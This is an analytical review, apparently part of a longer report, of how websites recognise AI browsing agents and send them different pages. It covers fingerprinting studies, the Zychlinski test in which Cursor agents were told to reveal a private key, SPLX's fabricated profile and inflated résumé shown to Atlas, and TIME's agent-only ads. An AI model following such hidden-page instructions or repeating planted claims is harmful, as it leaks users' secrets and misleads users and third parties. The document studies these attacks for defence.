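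A sandbox's traces of past use may need to be consistent with one another as well as individually plausible. For example, a computer whose Windows installation is three years old should have records of more than a few days' activity. Miramirkhani and colleagues found that many of these traces correlated with the age of the system, and built statistical models to help operators make a sandbox look consistently old.

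By 2026, sandboxes also lacked AI software. In *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes*, Sui, Noureddine and colleagues (2026) used the files of 284 open-source AI projects to compile lists of the traces that such software leaves on a Windows computer. In February 2026 they looked for these traces on seven sandbox platforms, including VirusTotal, ANY.RUN and Hybrid Analysis, and on three real computers with AI tools installed.

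The first test used 269 older checks of the kind that attackers use to detect virtual machines and sandboxes. The sandboxes triggered between 1.9% and 7.6% of these checks, and the real computers triggered 9.1% on average. The real computers looked slightly more artificial than the sandboxes partly because Windows 11 turns on some virtual-machine features by default. Traces of AI tools distinguished the real computers better, since twelve of them, such as settings folders for coding assistants and stored model files, appeared on the real computers and in none of the sandboxes.

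To check that AI software caused the difference, the team installed such software on a clean Windows computer in 214 steps. Of about 4,100 listed traces, the share found on the computer rose from 0.6% to 17.8%, while the results of the older checks hardly changed. However, this also implies that a computer without AI tools looks much like a sandbox by this measure, so malware that relied on it would skip many real victims' computers. The three real computers had identical, expensive hardware and do not represent computer users in general well. Sui and colleagues do not claim that any malware uses these particular checks.

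The team also faked as many of the traces as they could, and the share on the clean computer rose to 39.6%, more than twice the share on the computer with the real software. But simple tests of whether the traces' contents made sense exposed four of five as fake. The fifth was genuine, left over from the earlier installation.

Sui and colleagues describe the history of sandbox evasion as four generations, in which the defenders' work recurs more and more often.

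| What reveals the sandbox | Defenders' response | How often the work recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a virtual machine | Remove or disguise them | Once |
| Timing and simulation errors | Use a physical computer or a more faithful simulation | Once |
| Missing signs of use | Age the system artificially | Periodically |
| Missing AI software | Install and maintain current tools | Continuously |

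"Once" is optimistic for the first row, because Anubis already disguised several of its identifying details and Lindorfer and colleagues still found malware that recognized it from other details. The last row is based more on argument than on measurement. The most elaborate faking stage took only about three minutes to set up, and the team did not measure how much work it would take to keep a collection of real AI tools up to date.

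### Applying this to websites

A test that finds nothing suspicious shows only how a program or website behaved under the conditions of that test. If a site sends the same page to an ordinary browser and to an imitation agent, it may have recognized both as research, just as malware that recognized the laboratory's network could have hidden its malicious behavior in all four of Lindorfer's sandboxes. This is another reason to include a vendor's own agent in the comparison. Similarly, an agent's good behavior on test pages is mainly evidence of how it will behave on similar pages.

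Realism is a smaller problem in studies of websites than in malware analysis. Malware can examine the whole computer it runs on, while a website receives only what the visitor's browser sends and what scripts on the page can report. A sandbox operator has to imitate a victim's computer, but a researcher studying websites can often use the real agent and a real person's browser. The researcher can also save the pages in the agent's harness, where the site can't detect the recording. The visitor's history is harder to make realistic. A new account in an empty browser may look as unused as a freshly reset sandbox, and hundreds of visits on a regular schedule may look like a study.

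An operator that is too suspicious also loses targets. Malware that avoided virtual machines missed real victims once companies had moved their servers to virtual machines. Similarly, a site that wants to influence shopping agents gains nothing from an agent it mistakes for a researcher. A researcher's test setup therefore does not have to be perfectly realistic, as long as its remaining cues are also common enough among the visitors the operator wants to reach.

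The largest difference is that an investigator has more control over malware than over a website. An analyst who has a malware sample can copy it, run it repeatedly from the same starting point, feed it false answers and examine its code. A website's rules for treating visitors stay on its server, and a researcher sees only the resulting pages. The operator can change those rules between visits, or record the first visit and respond differently to the second, as the spammers did when they showed a scam only on a person's first visit. A researcher can use a new address and a fresh browser for every request, but this changes other traits that the site may be using.

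Some malware poses part of this problem because it gets its instructions from a remote server, whose responses may change from one minute to the next. This was one reason Kirat and colleagues ran each sample in all their test environments at the same time. They could at least restore their own machines to a clean state before every run, whereas a researcher cannot erase a website's records of earlier visits.

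## Controlled experiments on telling AI agents from people

Researchers who study cloaking from outside have to infer how a site recognizes its visitors. In 2026, four teams instead observed visitors as a site operator would. They recorded agents whose identity they knew, mostly on honey sites, which are websites that researchers build to record how visitors behave. They tested how well a program could identify each visitor from the records.

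In *FP-Agent*, Wang and colleagues compared seven browsing agents with 56 students. Fayolle and colleagues sent six agents and six simpler bots to sites with different defenses. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared six agent systems with 30 people and three web crawlers. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) assumed that a site had already detected an agent and asked whether the site could also identify the agent's language model.

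### How the teams collected their data

Wang's team built a site with three tasks: booking a flight, putting keyboards in a shopping cart and replying to a forum thread. Each visitor got a private address containing a random string, and the server rejected all other requests, which kept crawlers' visits out of the data. Five of the seven agents were commercial products: OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Atlas browser, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Manus. The other two, Browser Use and Skyvern, were open source. Each agent completed 1,000 trials, and the students contributed 546 records from their own computers.

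Fayolle's team used a simpler site, with a clock and a short form, and made ten copies, nine with at least one defense and one with none. To succeed, a visitor had to submit the form with a code that the page generated anew each time, which showed that the visitor had used the live page. The team made 1,449 visits in January and February 2026, but only 40 were by people, all of them by the authors themselves on two Linux laptops. The team recorded network addresses, encryption settings and browser traits, but not how visitors behaved.

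Kang's team designed seven pages to bring out differences between visitors. On one page, a button appeared only when the mouse pointer passed over a panel. On another, a quiz's answer buttons had labels in the page's code that did not match the visible text. A third showed a confirmation only after a delay. Each agent system and each crawler visited the site 30 times. The 30 people each went through the pages once, on a team member's laptop. Three of the systems (Browser Use, Skyvern and AutoGen, another open-source framework) ran on the same OpenAI model, and the other three used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

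All the teams trained classifiers on part of their records and tested them on the rest. The classifiers had to name the kind of visitor, such as "Skyvern" or "person", so mistaking one agent for another counted as an error even though the classifier had correctly recognized that the visitor was not a person.

### What an F1 score measures

Most of the results are F1 scores. Suppose a test includes 100 visits by a certain agent, and the classifier attributes 120 visits to that agent, 90 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its attributions that are right, is 90 ÷ 120 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of the agent's visits that it found, is 90 ÷ 100 = 0.90. The F1 score combines the two:

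F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 ÷ 1.65 ≈ 0.82

The F1 score is low if either precision or recall is low. A classifier that attributes only ten of an agent's 100 visits to the agent, and no other visits, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.10. The ordinary average of those numbers is 0.55, but the F1 score is 0.18.

When a test has several kinds of visitor, researchers often report the macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each kind. This gives a rare kind of visitor as much weight as a common one. For example, when Kang and colleagues used only encryption and connection settings, their classifier identified 77% of the visitors correctly but misidentified every Gemini visit. Gemini's F1 score of zero helped lower the macro F1 to 0.74.

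### Behavior was the strongest evidence

Three of the teams tested several kinds of evidence separately. The table shows F1 scores for Wang and colleagues and the percentage of visitors identified correctly for the other two teams.

| Evidence | Wang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | – | 60% | – |
| Encryption and connection settings | – | 45% | 77% |
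| Request headers | – | Included in browser traits | 82% |
| Timing of requests | – | – | 86% |
| Browser traits | 0.82 | 93% | – |
| Behavior on the page | 0.999 | – | 100% |
| Everything the team tested together | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

Both studies that measured behavior on the page could tell visitors apart almost perfectly by their typing, scrolling and mouse movement. The students typed more slowly than any agent and much less regularly. The agents also differed from one another, because each harness turns a model's decisions into clicks and text in its own way. Wang's team concluded that the agents in their standard form were not actively trying to avoid detection, so the result applies to undisguised agents.

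Behavior also depends on the task. When Wang's team trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, the F1 score for behavior alone fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for flight booking. One reason is that the tasks involved different actions, so the test included some kinds of behavior that were not in the training data. A site therefore cannot assume that a classifier trained on its checkout page will work on its help forum.

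Adding browser traits raised the scores on the unfamiliar task back to between 0.93 and 0.97. This recovery probably overstates how well the method would work elsewhere. The local agents ran on three of the researchers' computers, and the team found that most of these agents' browser traits largely reflected the computer. Because the same computers appeared in both training and testing, the classifier may have partly learned to recognize them.

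The test site also contributed to the perfect score in Kang's study. Four of the six systems skipped the page with the delayed confirmation in all 30 runs, and only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the button that appeared when the pointer passed over it. The classifier's 108 measures of behavior included which pages a visitor had reached, so these habits could help identify a system. An ordinary shop has no such pages, and Kang's team acknowledges that accuracy may vary with a site's design. The 100% figures also exclude the three crawlers, which run no scripts and so produced no behavior to measure, but this matters little because connection settings alone identified every crawler.

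### Why the studies seem to disagree about browser traits

Wang's team concluded that browser traits have limited power to identify agents, whereas Fayolle's team found them sufficient to identify most of the agents it tested. Much of this difference comes from which agents the classifiers confused with one another. In Wang's study, the classifier confused Atlas, Browser Use and Claude, which had identical browser fingerprints when they ran on the same Mac. In Fayolle's, it confused only two cloud versions of Browser Use, one of them advertised as stealthy. Neither classifier confused agents with people when it used browser traits.

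The choice of agents also affected the scores. Five of Wang's seven agents ran on the researchers' own computers and mostly had those computers' traits. Fayolle's set included ChatGPT agent, Skyvern and a version of Browser Use, which all ran in the cloud on machines with different settings from a typical home computer. When Fayolle's team gave the classifier only network addresses and encryption settings, it identified the cloud agents perfectly but the local ones less reliably.

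Part of the disagreement remains, because Claude and Browser Use ran locally in both studies, but only Fayolle's team could tell them apart by their browser traits. The most likely reason is that the two teams collected different traits. For example, the state of the browser's permissions was highly distinctive in Fayolle's data. Neither team tested the other's list of traits, though.

Another apparent conflict is between Kang's results and Fayolle's. In Fayolle's study, encryption settings alone identified every visit by ChatGPT agent. In Kang's, the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems had nearly identical network traits, and the paper suggests that they may share infrastructure. A simpler explanation would be that Kang's team used similar browsers for all three, which would make their connections look alike even if those of the vendors' own products differ. The team seems to have used the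 models through the vendors' developer interfaces, which generally leave the developer to supply a browser.

None of the studies shows how well browser traits separate agents from people in general. In Wang's study, the students' fingerprints did not overlap with the agents', but the students used their own computers while the agents used the laboratory's. Wang's team warns that overlap could occur in practice. In Kang's study, any network trait that seemed to identify people might only have identified the author's laptop. When the team removed the traits most likely to reveal a particular computer or network, the F1 score for recognizing people by their connection settings fell from 0.97 to 0.84. Fayolle's comparison was the best controlled in this respect, because people and local agents used the same two laptops and some used the same version of Chrome. But it included only 40 human visits,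 so each test contained only about eight of them.

### Agents that passed every defense

Fayolle's team also tested common defenses against agents. These included a robots.txt file, a filter on User-Agent strings, two kinds of CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from machines), and Anubis, which makes the visitor's computer solve a mathematical puzzle before granting access. They also included three free Cloudflare products, two of them together on one site, and two combinations of defenses.

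Two agents passed all nine defended sites: OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, and Claude for Chrome when it used the Sonnet 4.5 model. ChatGPT agent failed only on Turnstile, Cloudflare's alternative to CAPTCHAs, and on the combination of defenses that included it. The robots.txt file stopped only Scrapy, a simple scraping tool that obeys such files by default. The most effective single defense was Prosopo, a CAPTCHA that blocked all the simpler bots and, in every configuration tested, three of the six agents.

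Some of the visits that the team counted as blocked were refusals by the agent. Claude for Chrome refused to attempt the Prosopo CAPTCHA 20 times, and agents using Claude models sometimes cited guidelines against getting around such checks. A defense may therefore appear to work because a vendor trained its model to respect it, and that protection would not extend to an agent running on a less cooperative model.

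The results also depended on where the visits came from. Cloudflare's free bot-blocking let through even the simplest scrapers, which openly identified themselves. Fayolle's team found that it acted only on traffic from known data centers, and the scrapers were connecting from a university. The same tools might have been blocked if they had run on a rented server.

A classifier that combined network addresses, encryption settings and browser traits correctly identified 99% of visitors, including the agents that had got through every defense. A site may therefore still treat a visitor differently after it gets past the site's defenses.

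Wang's team found a similar gap. They turned on both AI-related controls in Cloudflare's free service and sent their seven agents to the site again. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which it lists as a verified bot and probably recognized because Manus identifies itself. It also blocked some requests under the names ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User, but these came from the vendors' servers. The Claude and Comet agents ran on the researchers' computers and finished their tasks.

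The team's own classifier recognized all seven agents, but the comparison favors it because it had been trained on those same agents performing the same tasks, and Cloudflare's service had not. The test covered only Cloudflare's free service, whose controls are mostly for crawlers and on-demand fetchers. It shows that a site relying on those controls could miss most browsing agents, but not how well Cloudflare's paid products or other commercial detectors would do.

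### How soon a site can tell

To treat an agent differently, a site has to recognize it during the visit. In Kang's study, the classifier reached a macro F1 of just over 60% after three requests, relying mainly on headers and connection settings. That is far better than guessing among so many kinds of visitor, but it still leaves many errors. Request timing, which worked well on complete visits, scored only around 30% at this stage because the classifier needed more requests to measure a visitor's pace.

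In Wang's study, detection accuracy leveled off after about one minute with both behavior and browser traits, and after about three minutes with behavior alone, by which time most of the agents had finished their tasks.

### From recognizing an agent to recognizing its model

The same agent can often run on different models, and models differ in which manipulative instructions they are likely to follow. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether a site could identify the model from the agent's actions on its pages. They ran 14 models in the same harness, Midscene.js, which shows the model screenshots and carries out the actions it chooses. Across 1,050 tasks, the models answered questions using Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon. A script the team added to the browser recorded clicks, key presses, scrolling, page changes and the time between them. Both websites were live, but neither operator took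 part.

The paper's headline F1 score of 96% was for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. The average over all 14 models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the task, and the lowest score was 45%. Guessing would give about 7%, so the models did leave recognizable traces. With only two candidate models, the average rose to about 97%.

Timing was the most informative evidence, especially how long an agent paused between actions and how much those pauses varied. The classifier might therefore have recognized the computers serving the models rather than the models themselves. To check this, the team ran three open-weight models on two kinds of serving software. A classifier trained on one kind still scored 0.83 to 0.84 on the other. The team did not vary the hardware or its location, both of which could change the timing. How well a model answered the questions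 had no significant relationship to how easy it was to identify, so the classifier was not simply grouping models by ability.

The method failed when classifiers were tested on a different harness from the one they were trained on. The team repeated part of the experiment with six of the models and a second harness, Browser Use, which gives the model the page's text as well as screenshots. Classifiers trained and tested on the same harness scored 0.80 to 0.83, while those tested on the other harness scored 0.10 to 0.21. Guessing among six models would score 0.17. Classifiers trained on a mixture of both harnesses scored 0.74 to 0.81.

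Kang's experiment ran the same model in three harnesses, and their behavior still distinguished all three perfectly. Fayolle's team found that switching models within an agent had no significant effect on its encryption settings. These results suggest that an agent's network traits reveal its software and where it runs, while its behavior reflects both the harness and the model.

A classifier trained on one website also performed poorly on another. It scored about 30% on Amazon after training on Wikipedia tasks, and 26% on Wikipedia after training on Amazon tasks. Even within Wikipedia, training on one set of questions and testing on another gave scores of only 41% and 50%. Training on both sets together brought the scores back up to 77% and 81%.

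A site operator could overcome these limits by collecting data on its own pages. The team took about three days to record all its visits and spent $2,890 on the models it accessed through vendors. Training a classifier then took about three seconds, and fewer than a third of the training visits were enough for close to the best accuracy. But the operator would have to repeat the collection for each new combination of model and harness it wanted to recognize.

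Visits from models missing from the training data are harder to classify. Lugoloobi's team left out one model at a time and tested whether the classifier could recognize that model's visits as coming from an unknown model. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, most models scored above 0.6, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.84 on one task. Seed-2.0-Lite was one of the easiest models to identify when it was in the training data, but when left out it scored below 0.5 on three of the four tasks because the classifier tended to label it as a familiar model. New models appear often, so a site using this method would regularly name the wrong one.

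The agent also has to stay on the site long enough to be recognized. The average score was 0.27 after ten recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, compared with 0.75 for complete visits.

Lugoloobi and colleagues argue that a site that knows which model is visiting could choose hidden instructions known to work on that model, or send an expensive model down needlessly long paths to run up its user's costs. An auditor who checked the site with a different model would then see nothing wrong. The team did not test any of these attacks, so the experiment supports only the claim that a site can identify the model. Random delays made identification harder only until the team retrained the classifier on delayed visits.

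### Why laboratory accuracy overstates performance on real traffic

Agents made 93% of the visits in Wang's data. On most real websites, the great majority of visitors are people, so even a small error rate can produce many false alarms. Wang's team cites a Cloudflare estimate that AI bots accounted for 8.7% of web page traffic in 2025. That figure includes training crawlers and on-demand fetchers, so the share from browsing agents must have been smaller.

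Suppose a site receives 100,000 visits, 1% of them from browsing agents. Its detector correctly flags 99% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. It will flag 990 of the 1,000 agents and 990 of the 99,000 people, so half of the visitors it flags will be human.

In general, if a is the share of visits that come from agents, r is the share of agents that the detector recognizes and f is the share of people that it wrongly flags, then

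precision = r × a ÷ [r × a + f × (1 − a)]

The table applies this formula to the same detector with different shares of agents.

| Share of visits from agents | Agents flagged per 100,000 visits | People flagged per 100,000 visits | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49,500 | 500 | 99% | 0.99 |
| 8.7% | 8,613 | 913 | 90% | 0.95 |
| 1% | 990 | 990 | 50% | 0.66 |
| 0.1% | 99 | 999 | 9% | 0.17 |

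Guessing which model is behind an agent adds errors. If the site in the 1% example named the right model for three quarters of the agents it flagged, only about 37% of all flagged visitors would be agents with their model correctly identified.

The laboratory tests included too few people to measure a small error rate, so even a classifier with a perfect score may wrongly flag some people as agents. When a test of n visits produces no errors, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible error rate at about 3 ÷ n. Kang's classifier made no mistakes on 30 human visits, so it could still wrongly flag up to 10% of people. Wang's test set contained about 109 human records, which gives a limit of nearly 3%. The true limit is probably higher, since each student contributed several records and all the students attended one university. People who use keyboard shortcuts, touchscreens or assistive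 software may behave differently from these students.

In the 1% example, 99% of flagged visitors would be agents only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than about one person in 10,000. Showing an error rate that low would take roughly 30,000 human visits with no false flags.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the site treats flagged visitors. A quick check takes a person a few seconds, while refusing the visit may lose the site a customer. False alarms are especially risky for an operator that wants to deceive agents secretly. In the 1% example, it would show the deceptive page to as many people as agents, and any of those people could report it. The risk is smaller if the page differs only in text that people can't see. It almost disappears if the operator targets only verified fetchers. These agents identify themselves most reliably, which also makes them the easiest to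 single out without being noticed, because an ordinary person's visit will hardly ever come from a vendor's published address or carry its signature.

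## Demonstrations and reported cases of pages shown only to agents

The experiments on recognizing agents ended once a classifier had identified the visitor. In 2025, two security companies also sent agents a different page to see how they would respond. In the summer of 2026, TIME magazine began doing this commercially, showing AI systems advertisements that were written for them and left out of the pages people read.

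### A page that asked for a secret

Zychlinski, of the software company JFrog, built a small internal website with a page of documentation for programmers. Human visitors got the documentation. If a script on the server classified the visitor as an AI agent, the server instead sent a page with instructions to authenticate using a private key stored on the user's computer. An agent that complied then received the documentation, so it could finish its task and the user had no obvious reason to suspect anything.

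Zychlinski tested Cursor, a coding assistant that can read web pages and run commands, separately with Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-5 Fast and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zychlinski reports that the attack succeeded in all cases, even though the page openly told the agent how to look up the key.

The paper doesn't say how many times Zychlinski tried each model. If it was once, the true success rate could be far below 100%, since an attack that works 37% of the time would still succeed three times in a row in about one case in 20. The paper lists many signals that a site could use to recognize an agent, but doesn't say which ones the script checked. It also doesn't say whether Cursor asked for permission before running commands. A user who had to approve each command might have noticed the request for the key.

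The test also had no control in which the server sent everyone the same page. An agent reads only its own copy, so it would probably have revealed the key just as readily if people had received the same request. The result is therefore mainly evidence about indirect prompt injection, and shows that a web page could get Cursor to reveal a secret with any of these three models. Cloaking would make such an attack harder for people and security scanners to discover, but to measure that benefit, Zychlinski would have needed people or scanners to inspect both versions of the site.

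Most of the paper describes an attack in which the agent's page looks identical to the human one but contains hidden instructions. In the test, the agent instead got a visibly different page with the request in plain text. One of the paper's proposed defenses, removing hidden elements before the model reads a page, would not have stopped this. Another proposal, having a separate part of the agent with few privileges read web pages, would have helped more. If that part had no access to the key, it could not have given the key away.

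### A fictional designer and five résumés

*OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes two tests by SPLX, an AI security company. SPLX published them in October, shortly after OpenAI released Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in. In both tests, the website chose which page to send based only on the visitor's User-Agent string.

For the first test, SPLX created a website for a fictional product designer, Zerphina Quortane. Ivan Vlahov, an engineer at the company, told CyberScoop that people saw what looked like a standard professional biography. Visitors that gave the name of an AI agent got a hostile profile with invented project failures and ethical violations. According to SPLX, Atlas and other AI tools repeated these accusations and described Quortane as unreliable and unfit to hire. Neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity warned the user of any inconsistency.

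The models accurately reported the page's content, although SPLX calls their answers hallucinations. They had no way to detect that the site showed people a different copy. They could have searched for other sources, but the designer was fictional and had an unusual name, so nothing else on the web could contradict the profile. Misleading an agent about someone with an employer's page and press coverage would probably be harder. The test is more realistic for people and small companies with little presence online.

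It is unclear how the server recognized Atlas by name, since many browsing agents send an ordinary Chrome user-agent string. SPLX says that Atlas read the résumés in its "retrieval mode," so OpenAI's fetcher, which identifies itself, may have requested the pages for the browser. If so, the results may not apply to pages that Atlas opens in its own window.

In the second test, SPLX wrote a job posting, a list of criteria and five résumés, each on its own page. Four of the résumés were the same for every visitor. The fifth, for a candidate called Natalie Carter, had a separate version for AI agents with grander job titles and added claims of leadership. Atlas scored Carter 88 out of 100 and ranked her first. SPLX then downloaded the versions shown to humans and gave them to the same model as local files. Carter's score fell to 26, the lowest of the five.

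The second run changed both the résumé and the way the model received it. But the other four candidates scored 78, 38, 34 and 27 in both runs, which suggests that the switch to local files had little effect. SPLX does not say how many times it ran the comparison, and the other candidates' identical scores don't show how much Carter's would vary between runs.

A better résumé gets a better score, and a recruiter who believed the embellished version might also have ranked Carter first. Cloaking lets applicants make false claims where former colleagues can't see them. But a recruiter who read the shortlisted résumés would find that the top candidate looked like the weakest, so the trick is most useful where software makes the decision and nobody reads the pages.

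### A more controlled test of how pages change answers

In 2026, Chen and colleagues examined the same basic question with controls the two demonstrations lacked. They took 331 pages from live websites that had returned different content when a request carried an agent's name, and gave six open-weight models both the agent's copy and the browser's copy. Each model summarized the page and answered a question about what the site offered. A separate model judged whether a user would get materially different information.

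Answers can also change because the page itself changes, so the team compared answers based on two browser copies of the same page. Those answers differed materially up to 25% of the time. Shortened pages raised that rate by 61 to 78 percentage points, depending on the model, and pages with substituted content raised it by 31 to 60 points. A second judging model agreed with the first on 88% of comparisons.

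The same team tested text meant to steer models. Some sites use llms.txt, a file of information for language models, to tell models how to describe the company or which of its products to recommend. The researchers collected 66 of these directives, and a language model wrote 118 questions whose answers the directives might affect. The tested models answered each question with and without the directive. Including it raised the share of answers that followed it by about 7 percentage points. The increase was nearly the same when the researchers warned the models that retrieved content was untrusted.

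That effect is far smaller than the complete success in Zychlinski's test, but the tasks were very different. The directives were mild, and the models had other text from the site to draw on. The llms.txt files were open to everyone, so this experiment measured steering without cloaking. SPLX's pages, by contrast, contained false facts and no instructions, so a filter that searched only for instructions would have missed them in both of SPLX's tests.

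The 2026 study tested six models released in 2024 or 2025, so it doesn't show whether newer agents are more careful. The models also answered from text that the researchers supplied, while a commercial agent might search for a second source or question an odd request.

### Where cloaking fits among other traps for agents

In March 2026, Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *AI Agent Traps*, a paper on web content designed to manipulate or exploit AI agents. It divides these traps into six classes by what they target.

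| Class of trap | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | What the agent perceives | Instructions hidden in a page's code |
| Semantic manipulation | How it reasons | One-sided wording that biases a summary |
| Cognitive state | What it remembers or learns | False statements planted in documents it searches |
| Behavioral control | What it does | Text that gets it to send out private data |
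| Systemic | Many agents at once | A signal that sends them all after one scarce resource |
| Human-in-the-loop | The person supervising it | Output that exploits the person's cognitive biases |

In "dynamic cloaking," a site detects that a visitor is an agent and adds malicious content that people never receive. It is one of four kinds of content injection. The other three hide instructions in page code, in the data of images and other media, or in formatting syntax.

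Franklin and colleagues write that there is evidence that malicious websites can do this, but they cite only Zychlinski's paper for it. They name the threat and place it in a larger scheme but add no evidence that it works, so both papers rely on the same internal test. They also describe the agent's page as visually identical to the human one. Zychlinski proposed such an attack, but the page in the experiment was not visually identical.

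The demonstrations don't fit into a single class, because cloaking concerns who gets a page while most of the other categories concern what the page does. Zychlinski's page was also a data exfiltration trap, a kind of behavioral control. SPLX's pages contained no hidden commands, so they were closer to semantic manipulation or to planting false information. Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that traps can overlap. Cloaking is not inherently malicious, since some defenders use it to send decoy pages to unwanted bots.

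There is much more evidence for some related traps. Franklin and colleagues cite a study of 280 web pages in which instructions hidden in the code changed models' summaries in 15% to 29% of cases. They also cite WASP, a set of staged attacks on web agents, in which simple injected instructions partly diverted agents in up to 86% of scenarios but achieved the attacker's full goal much less often. Results vary so much by model, task and definition of success that Zychlinski's report of success in all cases can't be compared with them without trial counts.

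### TIME's advertisements for AI agents

Franklin and colleagues suggest that businesses might set traps to get agents to endorse products without users realizing it. A few months later, TIME began selling ads aimed at agents, a more open way to influence them. Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* reported in July 2026 that the magazine had begun converting its web pages to Markdown in June to make them easier for AI systems to read. Mobian, an advertising technology company, produced the Markdown pages and the ads in them. The first advertisers included Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute, a professional organization.

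In *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, Lane (2026) investigated how this worked by requesting TIME's pages under the names of different browsers and bots. Schmalbach (2026) published a similar test two days later in *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*. The table shows what Lane and Schmalbach received.

| Name in the request | Lane | Schmalbach, for one article |
|---|---|---|
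| Chrome | Ordinary web page, 264 KB | Ordinary web page, 303 KB |
| Googlebot | Same as Chrome | Same as Chrome |
| ClaudeBot, PerplexityBot, OAI-SearchBot | Markdown, with an ad on about a quarter of pages | Markdown, 13 KB, no ad |
| GPTBot, ChatGPT-User | Refusal with one request program, Markdown with another | Refusal |
| Crawlers of Common Crawl and Meta | Refusal | Not reported |

The Markdown version is smaller largely because it leaves out design code, images and scripts, so the difference in size does not mean that most of the article was missing. More importantly, the Markdown versions contained advertising that the versions for people did not. Schmalbach requested TIME's list of the best inventions of 2025 under the name ClaudeBot and found a long section about Ally Bank. A page from the business section contained one about the Project Management Institute.

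The article in Schmalbach's test had none of the ads, so Schmalbach concluded that they appeared on list and section pages. Lane found them on ordinary articles too. The two findings are compatible, because a single article would probably have no ad if only about a quarter of pages have one.

Their results for GPTBot and ChatGPT-User are harder to reconcile. Lane's first test also produced refusals for these names, but a second program that sent the same names got Markdown with ads. This contradicted Lane's initial theory that TIME blocked training crawlers and live visits but sold advertising to search crawlers. Lane concluded that TIME's filtering service had probably rejected the first program because its encryption settings didn't match those of the bot whose name it sent. Schmalbach's refusals may have the same cause, although Schmalbach doesn't say in the post which program made the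 requests.

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues found what appears to be the same arrangement while surveying popular websites. It was the only case of sponsored text for agents that they reported. They identify the site only as a major news publisher, but they say their finding matches Schmalbach's report. All three pages they sampled from the site contained a bank's sponsored copy when requested under the name of any AI agent or AI crawler. Browsers and Googlebot got the pages without it.

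All of these tests sent requests under the names of AI bots from addresses that did not belong to the bots' vendors. They show that TIME did not reserve the ads for verified fetchers, but they don't directly show what ChatGPT or Claude received. TIME's chief operating officer, Mark Howard, confirmed the practice to Digiday and later said that the ads go to a list of about 70 approved agents and bots, according to Marketing Brew's *Some companies are using ads to influence AI agents* (2026). His confirmation makes the case much better established than outside tests alone would.

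TIME's public statements for AI systems did not fully match how its site behaved. Lane found that the site's llms.txt file allowed OpenAI, Perplexity and two other companies and disallowed everyone else. Anthropic was not among the allowed companies, but requests using its bots' names still received Markdown and ads.

### What the ads contain and what they are for

The Ally ad appears between the headline and the article. It opens with a sponsored-content label, then gives a description of the bank, tables of facts with a column for sources, and seven questions with answers. The questions are like ones someone might ask a chatbot, such as "Which banks offer early direct deposit?" Lane found that each answer named Ally first and was vague about its competitors. The ad ends with a machine-readable copy of the questions and answers and with legal disclaimers.

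On pages with an ad, Lane found that the ad made up between 41% and 70% of the file. Its share of the distinct information is smaller, because the questions and answers appear twice. An agent that opened one of these pages to read an article still received a large amount of advertising first.

Each request also gets a new identification number, which Lane and Schmalbach think is used to count how often bots load an ad. The links in the source column, which seem to support the bank's claims, carry this number through TIME's site to the bank's. TIME can then connect an agent's visit to a later click, which helps measure the ad's performance.

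Howard told Marketing Brew that such ads can correct false information that models spread about a brand. He described the aim as "getting those brand facts into that knowledge layer of the AI." Jonah Goodhart, Mobian's chief executive, said in Digiday that "maybe it's more important to influence the agent than even the human." He argued that an ad reaches one person at a time, while a change in what ChatGPT says about a brand could reach all of its users.

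The reports don't establish that this approach achieves its aim. An agent that opens a page uses the text for one answer. To affect other users, the text would have to enter a search index or a later model's training data, and the AI company could filter it out or give it little weight. Mobian asks AI search engines the questions in the ads and tracks how visible, favorable and accurate the answers are, but Digiday gives no results from this tracking. Lane and Schmalbach examined pages but did not test assistants' answers. Chen and colleagues report no separate result for this ad.

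A favorable answer about Ally could come from the bank's own website or from ordinary news coverage rather than from the ads. A useful test would compare answers about Ally before and after the campaign with answers about a similar bank that bought no ads. Better still, Mobian could randomly choose which questions to include in an ad and check whether answers to those questions changed more than answers to the rest.

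### Optimization or cloaking

Giving agents a Markdown version of the same article would raise few objections under the definitions that researchers and search engines use. Showing ads only to agents is more contentious, and the two groups apply different tests to it.

TIME and Mobian treat agent ads as part of helping brands appear accurately in AI answers. They say the important thing is that the information comes from the brand and is clearly labeled. Goodhart says AI systems look for trusted information about brands and Mobian provides it in a straightforward way. He and Howard also point out that agents already receive ads when they fetch publishers' ordinary pages. Lane credits TIME for labeling its agent ads, which no AI company's policy requires.

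Lane's test is whether a site sends materially different content from the same address depending on the visitor's User-Agent string, which Lane calls "the textbook definition of cloaking." A label does not change the result. Schmalbach also acknowledges the label and objects instead that readers don't know the second version exists. Green (2026), in *Why We Should Fear The Shadow Web We're Building For AI*, asks whether people are forgetting lessons they learned from search engine optimization.

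Chen and colleagues' definition agrees with Lane's, and they call the sponsored page the clearest case of agent-targeted cloaking that they observed. Whether the page counts as cloaking under Google's policy is less certain, because the policy depends on an intent to manipulate. TIME sends Google's search crawler the same page it sends people, and Lane suspects that it does so to avoid a penalty. Anyone writing an equivalent rule for AI answers would have to decide whether paying to influence them counts as manipulation. Mobian tracks accuracy, which fits the stated aim of correcting errors, but it also tracks favorability, which suggests that persuasion is part of the product too.

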